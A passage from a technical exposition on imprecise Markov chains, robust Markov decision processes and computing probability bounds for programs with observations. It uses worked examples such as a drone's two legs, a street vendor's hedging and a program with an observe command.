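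The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. Ten steps of the two-state chain can produce 1,023 histories after which a distribution has to be chosen, but the operator needs only 20 minimisations. The operator has to work with payoffs even when the question is about the probability of an event, for the same reason that the semantics of programs did. De Cooman and colleagues point out that an earlier method that pushed the probabilities of events forwards through the chain could return bounds wider than necessary.

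### What each reading assumes

The three readings of the two-state chain leave out some possibilities. For example, the switching probability might differ between a and b but never change. Two further questions help to tell the readings apart. How likely is the system to stay in a at the first step and switch at the second? And how likely is it to be in the same state after three steps as after one? These are the lowest probabilities:

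| The switching probability is | In a after two steps | Stays, then switches | Same state after steps 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one number throughout | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| a new number at each step | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| one number for each state | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| a new number for each state at each step | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| dependent on the whole history | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

So a fixed chain that switches with probability 0.8 in a and 0.2 in b is enough to give the answer of 0.2 to the original question, and the probabilities don't need to change over time.

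A traditional sensitivity analysis runs a model with one fixed chain, then with another, and reports the range of results. This corresponds to the first row, or to the third if the analyst varies the states separately. Liell-Cock and Staton's robot, with one named choice per move, belongs in the second row. In Hartfiel and Seneta's "Markov set-chains" from the 1980s, a whole table of transition probabilities is chosen at each step, as in the fourth row. De Cooman and colleagues use the last row, and proved that it gives the same bounds as the fourth for any payoff that depends on the state at a single time. The last column involves two times, so its bounds can differ between these two rows, because a chooser who remembers the state after step 1 can always give that state the minimum probability of 0.2 at step 3.

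Theorists of imprecise probability express some of these differences as kinds of independence. Consider the events "switches at step 1" and "switches at step 2", each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Under strong independence, we pick one probability for each event, multiply them to get a joint distribution, and include all mixtures of such distributions. This gives 0.32 for the original question. Epistemic irrelevance requires only that learning what happened at step 1 leaves the bounds for step 2 unchanged. The probability itself may change within those bounds, so the answer drops to 0.2. Requiring irrelevance in both directions doesn't raise the answer. Suppose the system switches twice with probability 0.1, never with probability 0.1, only at step 1 with probability 0.4, and only at step 2 with probability 0.4. Every conditional probability is then 0.2 or 0.8, and the system ends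 in a with probability 0.2.

The same ambiguity arose in computer science with interval Markov chains, which two groups introduced independently and interpreted differently. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006) compared the two interpretations in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties*. In an uncertain Markov chain, the environment picks one chain at the start and keeps it, as in the third row of the table. In an interval Markov decision process, the environment picks a distribution before every transition, and the choice may depend on the whole history, as in the last row. Their example is a channel that loses messages. The probability of a loss may depend on which channel is installed, or it may vary over time for unknown reasons.

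In PCTL, a logic for statements that put limits on probabilities, the two interpretations can disagree about a statement that contains at least two such limits. An example for the two-state chain is "from a, the system stays with probability at least 1/2, or it switches with probability at least 1/2". This is true of every chain with fixed probabilities, because the two probabilities add up to 1. In an interval Markov decision process, the checker takes a separate worst case for each half of the statement. Staying can have probability 0.2, and so can switching, so both halves fail. As with Elga's two bets, the two quantities depend on the same unknown, and taking their worst cases separately leaves out that connection.

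Keeping that connection makes the checking harder, because the unknown probabilities become variables that must have the same values throughout the formula, which leads to inequalities containing products of unknowns. Sen and colleagues gave algorithms for both interpretations that use memory polynomial in the size of the model, but proved that the problem for uncertain Markov chains is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely. In *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains*, Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for interval Markov decision processes and proved that the problem for uncertain Markov chains is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given number. Whether that problem is even in NP had been an open question since 1976.

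### Reaching a target with no deadline

Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska proved that the lower and upper probabilities of ever reaching a target are the same whether the environment picks a chain once or picks new transition probabilities at every step. The proof uses the earlier result that some memoryless deterministic scheduler attains each bound. In an interval chain, such a scheduler picks one distribution for each state and keeps it, which makes it a fixed chain.

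The same holds for the expected time to reach a target. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) relies on a theorem by Krak and colleagues that neither these times nor the probabilities of reaching a target change if we also allow all processes whose probabilities vary with time and history. The theorem requires the set of chains to be rectangular, meaning that the credal set in each state is independent of what happens in the others. It also requires that there is no deadline, since with one the worst choice can depend on the time left, as it did on the runway.

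*Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for computing the bounds that is similar to strategy iteration. The method starts with any chain in the set and solves linear equations for its probabilities of reaching the target. In each state, it then switches to the corner of the credal set that most improves the result, and solves the equations again. In the paper's experiments, the method needed far fewer rounds than its theoretical limit.

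The lower and upper probabilities satisfy equations like those for games. Sangalli and colleagues show that, once we set aside the states where the answer is plainly 0 or 1, the equations for the lower probability have only one solution, while those for the upper probability can have several. Suppose that in some state the system stays put with a probability between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise is equally likely to reach the target or a dead end. The upper probability of reaching the target is 1/2, but every number from 1/2 to 1 satisfies the equation, because staying put with probability 1 leaves any value unchanged. The smallest solution is always the correct one. A program that starts from 1 and works downwards may never find it, as with value iteration for games.

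### The long run

After enough steps, an ordinary Markov chain usually forgets where it started. An imprecise chain can forget its start too, but what remains is a credal set. Suppose a working machine breaks down on any day with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and a broken one returns to work with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Repeated use of the operators gives these bounds on the probability that it is working:

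| Days | Lower, if working now | Lower, if broken now | Upper, if working now | Upper, if broken now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.889 | 0.888 |
| limit | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.889 | 0.889 |

De Cooman and colleagues proved that the bounds converge in this way, to limits that do not depend on the start, whenever the chain is "regularly absorbing". This means that:

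- there is a group of states that the system can be in, with positive upper probability, after any sufficiently large number of steps from any start;
- from every state outside the group, the lower probability of being in the group after some number of steps is positive.

Both of the machine's states belong to the group. Adding a third state, "in storage", which the machine leaves with a probability between 0 and 0.5 and never re-enters, violates the second condition, because a machine in storage may stay there forever. The upper probability of being in storage is always 1 for a machine that starts there and 0 for one that starts in another state, so it continues to depend on the starting state.

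The condition guarantees convergence, but the limits may be useless. Suppose a system alternates between a and b, except that at each step, with probability 0.1, an unknown influence picks the next state. De Cooman and colleagues show that the bounds on the probability of being in a then approach 0 and 1. A single pick is enough to shift the alternation so that the system is in a at step 1,000, and the probability of no picks in 50 steps is about 0.5%.

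The fraction of time the system spends in a is much easier to predict. In each state it switches with a probability between 0.9 and 1, so in the long run it spends between 47.4% (0.9/1.9) and 52.6% (1/1.9) of its time in a. De Bock and T'Joens (2021) prove in *Average Behaviour of Imprecise Markov Chains* that such bounds on long-run averages hold with probability 1, for any payoff on the states and for six versions of the imprecise Markov chain. Their theorem needs weaker conditions than an earlier one and gives tighter bounds. A factory manager can therefore get useful bounds on average output from a model that gives no information about any particular day.

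### Continuous time

Infections and equipment failures can happen at any moment, so modellers often describe them by rates. If an event has a rate of 3 per week, it happens within a short time Δ, measured in weeks, with probability of about 3Δ. Krak, De Bock and Siebes (2016), in *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, allow a set of possible rates in each state. Their lower transition rate operator Q gives the lowest rate at which the expected payoff can change:

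(Qf)(x) = the smallest value, over allowed rates r, of the sum over y of r(y) · (f(y) − f(x)).

Over a short time Δ, the lower expectation of f is approximately f + ΔQf. Repeating this step over the full time approximates the bound, and the approximation converges to the exact bound as Δ goes to zero.

Suppose a guest is infected one week before a wedding, becomes contagious at a rate between 1 and 3 per week, and then recovers at a rate of 1 per week. If the first rate is fixed, the probability that the guest is contagious at the wedding is at most 0.478, reached at a rate of about 2.8. If that rate may vary over time, the maximum is 0.534, reached when the rate is 1 until about four days before the wedding and 3 from then on. Delaying contagion in this way leaves the guest less time to recover before the wedding.

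The second figure is 0.585 when computed with one-day steps and 0.535 with one-hour steps. *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2017), a separate paper with the same main title, develops methods of this kind with a guaranteed limit on the error.

An infection does not speed up because a wedding is four days away, but its rate could still happen to change at the wrong moment, so 0.534 is the right bound if the rate may drift for unknown reasons. If the rate depends only on the strain of the virus and stays constant, 0.478 is a valid bound and 0.534 is higher than necessary.

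### When the loosest reading is too loose

As with schedulers, the loosest reading is always safe, and it is the right one when the environment can react to the system. When the transition probabilities are fixed but unknown, the question is how much precision this reading loses.

*Imprecise Transition Matrices for Markov Cohort Models* (Iskandar, 2026) applies imprecise transition probabilities to a medical decision. Some people who have had an unexplained stroke have a small opening between the upper chambers of the heart, which doctors can close to lower the risk of another stroke. Health economists compare treatments like this using a Markov chain whose states are health conditions, then convert the health gained into money at a fixed price and subtract the costs. With the single set of transition probabilities estimated from the data, closure came out slightly better. Across all the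 transition probabilities that the data allowed, the difference ranged from negative to positive, so the evidence did not establish that closure was worth its cost.

Iskandar derives the bounds from counts of observed transitions using the imprecise Dirichlet model, which in effect adds a small number of imaginary patients whose outcomes are unknown. If none of 20 real patients had a second stroke and we add one imaginary patient, the probability of a second stroke lies between 0 and 1/21. An ordinary estimate would be 0, treating an event not yet observed as impossible.

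The loosest reading did not widen the bound here, because each uncertain set of transition probabilities depended on one unknown number, and raising that number always moved the final result in the same direction. The worst value was therefore the same at every step, so a fixed chain attained the bound. In the wedding example, the direction depends on the day, because becoming contagious sooner makes the guest more likely to be contagious in the next few days but also more likely to have recovered by the end of the week.

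Links between states can also make the bounds wider than necessary. Iskandar lists three ways these links arise in medical models. The same unknown quantity, such as an underlying event rate, may affect several states. The analyst may require the model to reproduce an observed total, such as overall survival. Or the analyst may calculate the probabilities for treated patients by multiplying those for untreated patients by an estimated effect. In each case, changing the probabilities in one state limits what they can be in another, but the lower transition operator does not account for this limit. Finding an exact bound then requires optimising over all the linked probabilities at once, which is usually much harder.

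Even when the unknown probability changes over time, requiring it to be the same in both states at each step can raise the lower bound considerably. In the two-state chain, under this requirement, the system is in a after ten steps with probability at least 0.497. The operator lets the probability in a differ from the one in b, and its lower bound is only 0.2.

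## How is a policy chosen when the transition probabilities are uncertain?

An engineer who doesn't know a pump's exact failure rate still has to decide how often to service it. A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) adds such decisions to an imprecise Markov chain. In each state, a controller picks an action, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks the next-state distribution from a set. The aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case (lower) expected reward.

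*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the model back to 1973. Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the standard method for solving it in 2005.

### The robust Bellman equation

Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s. Rewards that arrive later count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a number γ below 1, which we can also read as the probability that the process continues for another step. The guaranteed value v(s) of each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

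v(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γ · L(s, a),

L(s, a) = the smallest value, over distributions q allowed for s and a, of the sum over s′ of q(s′) · v(s′).

L is the lower transition operator from the last section, applied to each action separately. Value iteration solves the equation, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size.

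Suppose an action leads to states worth 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities known only within bounds. As before, we give each state its lower bound and then hand out the remaining probability, here 0.5, starting with the worst state:

| Value of next state | Bounds | Lower bound | Added | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
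| 10 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The worst-case value is 0.3 · 5 + 0.2 · 10 = 3.5. If the engineer's best estimate of the probabilities is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the action's estimated value is 5. Suppose another action is certain to give 4. A controller that used the estimate would choose the first action, while a robust controller would choose the second. Starting with the best state instead gives the upper value, 8. Some learning systems use upper values to decide what to explore, since an action that might be very good is worth trying.

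Another common set limits the total error in a distribution instead of the error in each probability. If the errors in the three estimates may add up to at most 0.2, nature moves 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worst, and the value falls from 5 to 4.

### An unknown shared by two states

The equation minimises over the transition probabilities in each state separately, so it is exact when the set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities possible in one state don't depend on those chosen in others. This condition fails when the probabilities in different states are linked, as in the medical models.

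Suppose a drone delivering a parcel has to fly two legs in opposite directions in a steady wind. It completes the first leg with probability p and the second with probability 1.4 − p, where p is between 0.5 and 0.9, because a wind that helps on one leg hinders on the other. The trip succeeds with probability p(1.4 − p), which is never below 0.45. The value from the robust Bellman equation is computed with the worst wind for each leg separately, which gives 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. If a van could deliver the parcel with probability 0.4, the policy computed from this equation would use the van, although flying has the higher guaranteed probability of success.

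The lower bound of 0.25 is still valid, and it is exact if the wind can turn between the legs. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if nature chooses again at every step after seeing the current state, any set gives the same guarantee as the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

A shared unknown can also let the controller hedge. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a coin toss sends a street vendor to one of two pitches. The probability of rain, p, is unknown and may be anything from 0 to 1. At the first pitch she sells ice cream, earning 1 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. At the second she can stay closed and earn nothing, or sell umbrellas, earning 1 if it rains and losing 1 if it doesn't.

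| Plan for the second pitch | Expected earnings before the coin toss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| stay closed | (1 − p)/2 | 0 |
| sell umbrellas | p/2 | 0 |
| toss another coin to decide | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Selling umbrellas half the time exactly offsets the risk that rain poses to the ice cream. But a vendor who knew from the start that she was going to the second pitch should stay closed, because selling umbrellas with any positive probability exposes her to a loss. The best action at the second pitch therefore depends on how likely she was to end up there. The robust Bellman equation cannot represent this dependence, since it gives each state one value however the process reached it. It takes the worst weather at each pitch separately and returns 0.

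Grand-Clément shows that, for a closed convex set, the equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and values of γ only if the set is rectangular. Rectangularity is also necessary for there always to be a single policy that is best from every starting distribution.

### Does nature see the action?

Rectangular sets come in two kinds. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, nature has a separate set of distributions for each state-action pair. An s-rectangular set may link the distributions for different actions in the same state, but not those in different states. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a 2024 review, explains the difference by having nature choose after seeing the controller's action in the first kind and before seeing it in the second.

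*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that reduces to a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, and the second gives 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise, where x is between 0.1 and 0.9. If x can depend on the action chosen, the worst case is 0.9 for the first action and 0.1 for the second, and the expected reward is 55 either way. If x must be fixed before the action is drawn, the controller can toss a fair coin between the actions and get an expected reward of 75 for every x.

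As in the turn-based and concurrent games from earlier, the controller may need to randomise only if nature doesn't see its action. Grand-Clément proves that the controller never has to mix more than n + 1 actions in a state with n independent unknowns, so two actions are enough in this example.

We can turn an (s, a)-rectangular robust MDP into a turn-based game by adding a state for each state-action pair, where nature chooses the transition probabilities. If each uncertainty set is the convex hull of finitely many points, nature only needs to choose among those points, so the game is finite and the algorithms for stochastic games apply. For an s-rectangular set, the agent and nature have to choose simultaneously.

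### Which sets are manageable?

Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem worked out in 2013 how the shape of the set affects the difficulty of the problem. The table, based on the summary by Suilen and colleagues, shows what kind of policy the controller may need and how hard it is to compute the worst case for a given policy, when nature fixes its choice at the start:

| Set | Policy, if convex | Difficulty, if convex | Policy, if not convex | Difficulty, if not convex |
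|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s, a)-rectangular | deterministic, memoryless | polynomial | deterministic, memoryless | NP-hard |
| s-rectangular | randomised, memoryless | polynomial | randomised, with memory | NP-hard |
| neither | randomised, with memory | NP-hard | randomised, with memory | NP-hard |

Memory helps when the controller can learn what nature chose. Suppose a device has two buttons, only one of which is live, and each press of the live button earns 1. If the wiring is fixed, the controller can toss a coin to choose the first button, see whether it worked, and press the live button from then on, so ten presses earn at least 9.5 on average. The set of possible devices becomes convex if we add devices that pick the live button at random before each press, with some fixed probability. One of these uses a fair coin, so the controller can learn nothing useful from earlier presses, and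 the guaranteed average falls to 5. It is also 5 if nature can rewire the original device before every press.

With non-rectangular sets, computing the worst-case reward is NP-hard even when the controller has no choices to make, as Grand-Clément shows by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues. A traveller starts in the first of n towns and moves at random along one-way roads between them, and the controller earns 1 whenever the traveller is in the first town. Nature sets the probability of each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out. Under this condition, the average time between visits to the first town is at most n steps. Because later rewards count for less, the total reward is lowest if every return takes exactly n steps, which requires a round trip through all the towns. The worst-case reward is therefore 1/(1 −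 γⁿ) exactly when such a round trip exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

Links between uncertain rewards in different states can cause the same difficulty. If the transition probabilities are known, the problem stays manageable even with these links, because the expected total reward is linear in the individual rewards. But *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that when linked rewards are combined with (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty in the transitions, finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard.

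Researchers have looked for sets that allow some links between states without making the problem intractable. Grand-Clément covers three:

- In a "lightning does not strike twice" set, only a limited number of states may depart from their normal probabilities.
- A k-rectangular set generalises this. Nature's earlier choices may restrict its later ones, but only in k different ways, so the model can keep track of them.
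- In an r-rectangular set, every transition distribution is a known mixture of r unknown distributions, and nature picks each of the r separately.

The first kind suits the drone. Suppose each leg normally succeeds with probability 0.9, and bad wind can lower this to 0.5 on at most one of them. We extend the state to record whether the bad wind has already struck. The worst-case probability of success on the second leg is then 0.9 if it has and 0.5 if it hasn't, so the trip succeeds with probability at least 0.45 in both cases. This matches the exact answer for a steady wind. The extra information makes the model larger, and these methods also need assumptions that depend on the kind of set.

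### Checking all policies or finding one

Verifying that a property holds under every policy is easier than finding the best policy. If harm must be unlikely whatever the scheduler does and whatever the true probabilities are, both sets of choices are demonic, so one player makes them all. We look for the smallest numbers v(s) that are at least the expected value of v at the next state, for every action and every allowed distribution. This gives infinitely many constraints, but when the allowed distributions form a set such as one defined by intervals, duality replaces them with a short list of linear constraints.

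In 2013, Alberto Puggelli and colleagues used duality to check properties in PCTL, the logic of probability limits from the last section, on MDPs with convex uncertainty. Their algorithm takes polynomial time for many kinds of convex set, including intervals. In *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs*, Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál (2014) merge states that behave alike to shrink the model before checking it. Merging takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the amount of uncertain branching, which their case study suggests can be small even in large models.

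For more complex temporal properties, such as "visit the depot before the customer", tools add a record of progress to each state and then solve an ordinary reachability problem. Many algorithms also require all the distributions in a set to give positive probability to the same transitions. Suppose a vehicle leaves a junction for its target with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1 at each step, and otherwise stays put. It eventually arrives with probability 1. Rounding the lower bound down to 0 would reduce the lower probability of arrival from 1 to 0.

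The model checkers PRISM and Storm and the newer tool IntervalMDP.jl all handle interval MDPs. In 2024, Suilen and colleagues found little general software for other kinds of uncertainty set. They also report that researchers seem to prefer policy iteration to value iteration for robust MDPs because it solves fewer inner problems, though nobody had tested this extensively.

An ordinary MDP can be written as a linear program, so the strongly polynomial algorithm that Huiberts reported in November 2026 applies to it directly. The algorithm also applies to the one-player verification problem above and to finding the worst case of a fixed policy, whenever duality turns these problems into linear programs.

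Finding the best robust policy by linear programming is difficult. Iyengar observed that the natural robust counterpart of the linear program for ordinary Markov decision processes is not convex, because the controller maximises while nature minimises. Grand-Clément gives a linear program for (s, a)-rectangular sets, but it has a separate block of variables for every deterministic policy. With two actions in each of 20 states, that is over a million blocks. For s-rectangular sets, the optimal value can be irrational even when the data are rational. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, all the data are whole numbers except the discount factor γ = 1/2, yet the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and has an irrational value. No linear program with rational data can return that value exactly, because its optimal value is always rational.

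The quasipolynomial algorithm for stochastic games in the *OpenAI Math Collection* is closer to what the (s, a)-rectangular case needs. However, the game formulation requires listing every corner of nature's sets of transition probabilities, and there can be very many. For an action with 20 possible next states, each with a probability between 0 and 0.1, the set has 184,756 corners.

### When the controller cannot see the state

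In a robust partially observable MDP, the transition probabilities are uncertain and the controller receives only signals about the state. When the controller observes the state fully and the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular, the best guaranteed discounted reward is the same whether nature chooses the probabilities once or again at each step. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) show in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that the two rewards can differ under partial observation.

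Suppose a train starts either at a junction or one stop before it, with equal probability. At each step, a train at the junction stays there with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise moves on to a station, where it spends one step before leaving for good. The controller has one chance to load a parcel. If it can see the train, it simply waits until the train is at the station, and always succeeds. If it can't, it has to choose a time in advance:

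| What the controller sees | Delay probability fixed | Delay probability may change |
|---|---|---|
| the train | 1 | 1 |
| nothing | 0.18 | 0.167 |

With a fixed delay probability p, the controller should load after two steps, which succeeds with probability (1 − p)(1 + p)/2. The lowest value is 0.18, at p = 0.8. If the delay probability can change between steps, nature can use 0.2 on the first step, so that a train starting at the junction probably leaves too early, and 0.8 on the second, so that a train still at the junction probably leaves too late. Loading after two steps then succeeds with probability 0.12. The controller can raise its guarantee to 1/6 by loading after one step with probability 1/6 and after two steps otherwise.

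Only one distribution in this model is uncertain, so the set is rectangular, yet nature still gains by changing its choice. The worst delay depends on when the controller plans to load, which can't be inferred from the train's position. The survey by Suilen and colleagues cites a result that the two readings agree again for discounted rewards if nature has no memory. Without memory, nature could not treat the first step differently from the second.

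Bovy and colleagues define these models as games in which both players may have incomplete information, and the modeller must specify when nature commits and what it sees. They found that earlier papers had made different unstated assumptions, and so had assigned different values to what looked like the same model. Whether nature sees the controller's last action also matters, as it did in the choice between 55 and 75. The uncertainty may instead be in the sensors, and Bovy and colleagues show how to convert such a model into one with known sensors by adding states.

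The undecidability of ordinary POMDPs carries over to robust models, so practical methods search for good policies without guaranteeing that they are optimal. Some use convex optimisation, and others train a neural network to act as the policy.

The problem is easier in a multi-environment MDP, where the true model is one of a finite list of fully specified MDPs and only its identity is hidden, as with the original two-button device. The uncertainty set is usually not rectangular, but the controller sees the state and can learn which MDP is the true one from the transitions it observes. Suilen and colleagues report that an algorithm needs only memory polynomial in the size of the model to decide whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 in every environment. For POMDPs in general, the same question requires exponential time.

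## How are probability bounds computed for a program that also observes evidence?

For a program without unknowns, conditioning on the evidence from its observe commands takes one division:

P(target, given the evidence) = P(target and evidence) / P(evidence).

A scheduler can change both numbers. It can raise the result by making the target more likely, or by making runs that would miss the target contradict the evidence, so that they no longer count. The backward calculations used so far resolve one choice at a time and do not account for this second option.

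### Why the best local choice can be wrong

Gürtler and Kaminski illustrate the problem with a program much like this one:

```
if flip(0.5) then return flip(0.75)
if nflip() then
    observe(flip(0.5));  return flip(0.5)
else
    observe(flip(0.05)); return flip(0.05)
```

We want the highest probability that it returns true, given that any observation succeeds. Taken by themselves, the last four lines return true with probability 0.5 if nflip() is true and 0.05 if it is false, because the observed coin has no effect on the returned one. So true looks ten times better. Over the whole program, the order reverses:

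| nflip() | Returns true and evidence holds | Evidence holds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 2/3 |
| false | 0.375 + 0.00125 = 0.37625 | 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525 | 301/420, about 0.717 |

The first line returns true three times out of four, more often than either of the other branches. The best choice therefore makes the rest of the program fail its observation as often as possible, which leaves the first line with a larger share of the remaining runs. If the first line used flip(0.55) instead, true would be the better choice, with 0.533 against 0.526. The two options tie at flip(0.575), so the better choice depends on the rest of the program.

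Earlier languages avoided the difficulty or got it wrong. According to Gürtler and Kaminski, ProbLog supports both evidence and decisions but forbids combining them, and IBAL has a command that picks the locally best option.

McIver and Morgan's calculus also resolves each nondeterministic choice where it occurs, by keeping the smaller or larger of two values. Jansen, Kaminski and colleagues (2015) proved in *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* that no calculus of this kind can also handle evidence. In a version of their counterexample, the scheduler minimizes the expected value of x given the evidence. Half the time, the program sets x to 1. Otherwise the scheduler either sets x to 2 or tosses a fair coin that either contradicts the evidence or sets x to 2.1. On its own, the first option is better, with 2 against 2.1. In the whole program, the second is better, because it gives (0.5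 · 1 + 0.25 · 2.1) / 0.75, or about 1.37, while the first gives 1.5. The calculus would have to keep the first option when the choice stands alone and the second in the whole program, but it compares the same two values in both cases.

The same six researchers (Olmedo, Gretz and colleagues) published the theorem in a journal in 2018, in *Conditioning in probabilistic programming*. It assumes that the calculus replaces every choice with one of its two options before looking at the surrounding program. Storing more information about each option doesn't help, because the calculus still discards one of them. The theorem doesn't apply to Gürtler and Kaminski's semantics for noDice, which keeps every option. Their semantics represents each part of a program as a convex set of distributions, each of which sums to the probability of the evidence rather than to 1, and divides by that probability only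 at the end. This defines the right answer, but computing the whole set is rarely feasible.

### Sending failed runs back to the start

The first algorithm for MDPs with evidence, from 2008, worked through the schedulers one by one and took exponential time. In 2014 Christel Baier and colleagues found a polynomial-time method. It changes the model so that any run that contradicts the evidence goes back to the start. If the evidence is possible, the ordinary probability of reaching the target in the new model equals the conditional probability in the original.

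For the program above, the highest probability v satisfies

v = max(0.5 + 0.25v, 0.37625 + 0.475v).

In each option, the first number is the probability of returning true on this attempt, and the number in front of v is the probability of starting again. The first option alone would give v = 2/3. The second gives v = 0.717, which solves the whole equation.

Jansen and colleagues apply the same idea to the program text. They show that a loop can replace the observe commands of a program without nondeterministic choice, by rerunning the program until every observation succeeds. Conversely, an observe command can replace a loop whose passes don't depend on each other, which usually makes the program easier to analyse. Their example simulates a fair coin with a biased one by tossing the biased coin twice, starting again if the results match, and otherwise using the first result. With an observe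 command, the program tosses the coin twice and observes that the results differ. If the coin lands heads with probability p, heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability p(1 − p), so given that the results differ, the first is heads with probability 1/2 for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Restarting also works when the evidence is itself uncertain. *CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations* (2024) studies systems that change state at random times, where the observations record what the system looked like but not exactly when. The scheduler picks the time of each observation, and any run that does not match the observations restarts.

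The method does not extend to rewards that build up during a run, such as the energy a robot uses before reaching its goal. Baier and colleagues give a counterexample in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017). With this method, the total would include energy used on discarded attempts. The best choice can also depend on how much reward the run has already collected, since that affects whether it is better to keep the run or have it discarded.

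The restart method has a practical weakness when it is used to compute probabilities. If one run in a million agrees with the evidence, runs restart about a million times on average, and value iteration may stop far from the answer, as it did with the delivery robot that usually stayed put. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, tried the method on 318 benchmarks with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and got wrong answers on 171. They counted an answer as wrong only if it was off by more than a thousandth of the true value, and many were off by far more.

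### Testing one threshold at a time

Češka and colleagues avoid restarts by asking an easier question: is the highest conditional probability at least t, for a given number t? Multiplying both sides by P(evidence) turns this into the question of whether some scheduler can make

P(target and evidence) − t · P(evidence)

at least 0. This difference is an ordinary expected payoff. A run that agrees with the evidence and reaches the target pays 1 − t, a run that agrees with the evidence and misses the target pays −t, and a run that contradicts the evidence pays nothing.

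With the payoff fixed, the backward calculation works again. At t = 0.7, the first line of the program is worth 0.75 · 0.3 − 0.25 · 0.7 = 0.05. If nflip() is true, the remaining lines are worth 0.5 · (0.5 · 0.3 − 0.5 · 0.7) = −0.1. If it is false, they are worth 0.05 · (0.05 · 0.3 − 0.95 · 0.7) = −0.0325. The scheduler picks false because −0.0325 is larger, and this choice depends on the rest of the program only through t. Averaging with the first line gives −0.025 for true and 0.00875 for false. Since 0.00875 is positive, the maximum is above 0.7.

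To find the maximum itself, the algorithm halves an interval repeatedly, starting from 0 and 1:

| t | Score if true | Score if false | The maximum is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.11375 | above 0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.0625 | −0.0175 | below 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.03125 | 0.048125 | above 0.625 |

At most 20 tests give an accuracy of one in a million, however rare the evidence is. Here the search can stop after three, because choosing false is best at both 0.625 and 0.75. Each scheduler's score is a straight line in t, so a scheduler that is best at both ends of an interval is best everywhere in between. One division then gives the exact value for choosing false, 301/420.

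This shortcut lets the tool finish many more benchmarks when it computes with exact fractions. With a limit of ten minutes per benchmark, plain bisection failed to finish 106 of the 318, the restart method 60, and bisection with the shortcut 9. In floating-point arithmetic, bisection with the shortcut gave the right answer every time. The gain is largest for models without cycles, where each test takes time proportional to the size of the model, while the restart method adds cycles.

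A scheduler that makes the evidence impossible needs special treatment, because its conditional probability is 0/0. Suppose a program sets x to 2 with probability 3/4, and otherwise lets the scheduler choose between 2 and 5. The program then observes that x is greater than 3. A scheduler that always chooses 2 makes this evidence impossible. Its score is 0 for every t, so it would pass every test. Češka and colleagues remove such schedulers in advance by finding the part of the model where a scheduler can avoid the evidence forever and forcing it to leave that part. Gürtler and Kaminski instead define 0/0 as 0. This doesn't change the highest probability when the evidence is possible, but it can reduce the lowest probability to 0.

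Evidence also changes what a scheduler needs to remember. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a parcel gets damaged, and a clerk then decides whether to send a photograph of it. We want the highest probability of damage, given that a photograph arrives. This is 1 if the clerk remembers the toss, because he can photograph only damaged parcels, but at most 1/2 if he has no record of it. Anyone modelling a report, an alarm or a photograph therefore has to decide what its sender has seen. The current state is enough for ordinary reachability, but with evidence the best scheduler may need three modes: one for before the run has met either the target or the evidence, one for after the target, when it only maximizes the probability of the evidence, and one for after the evidence, when it only maximizes the probability of the target.

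### Evidence about an unknown that stays the same

Both methods let the scheduler choose separately in every state. This can make a bound far too loose when the unknown has a single value. Suppose the two tosses must differ and the coin's probability of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8. If that probability is the same for both tosses, the first is heads with probability 1/2. If it may change between tosses, the probability that the first is heads ranges from 6% (0.2 followed by 0.8) to 0.64/0.68, or 94% (0.8 followed by 0.2).

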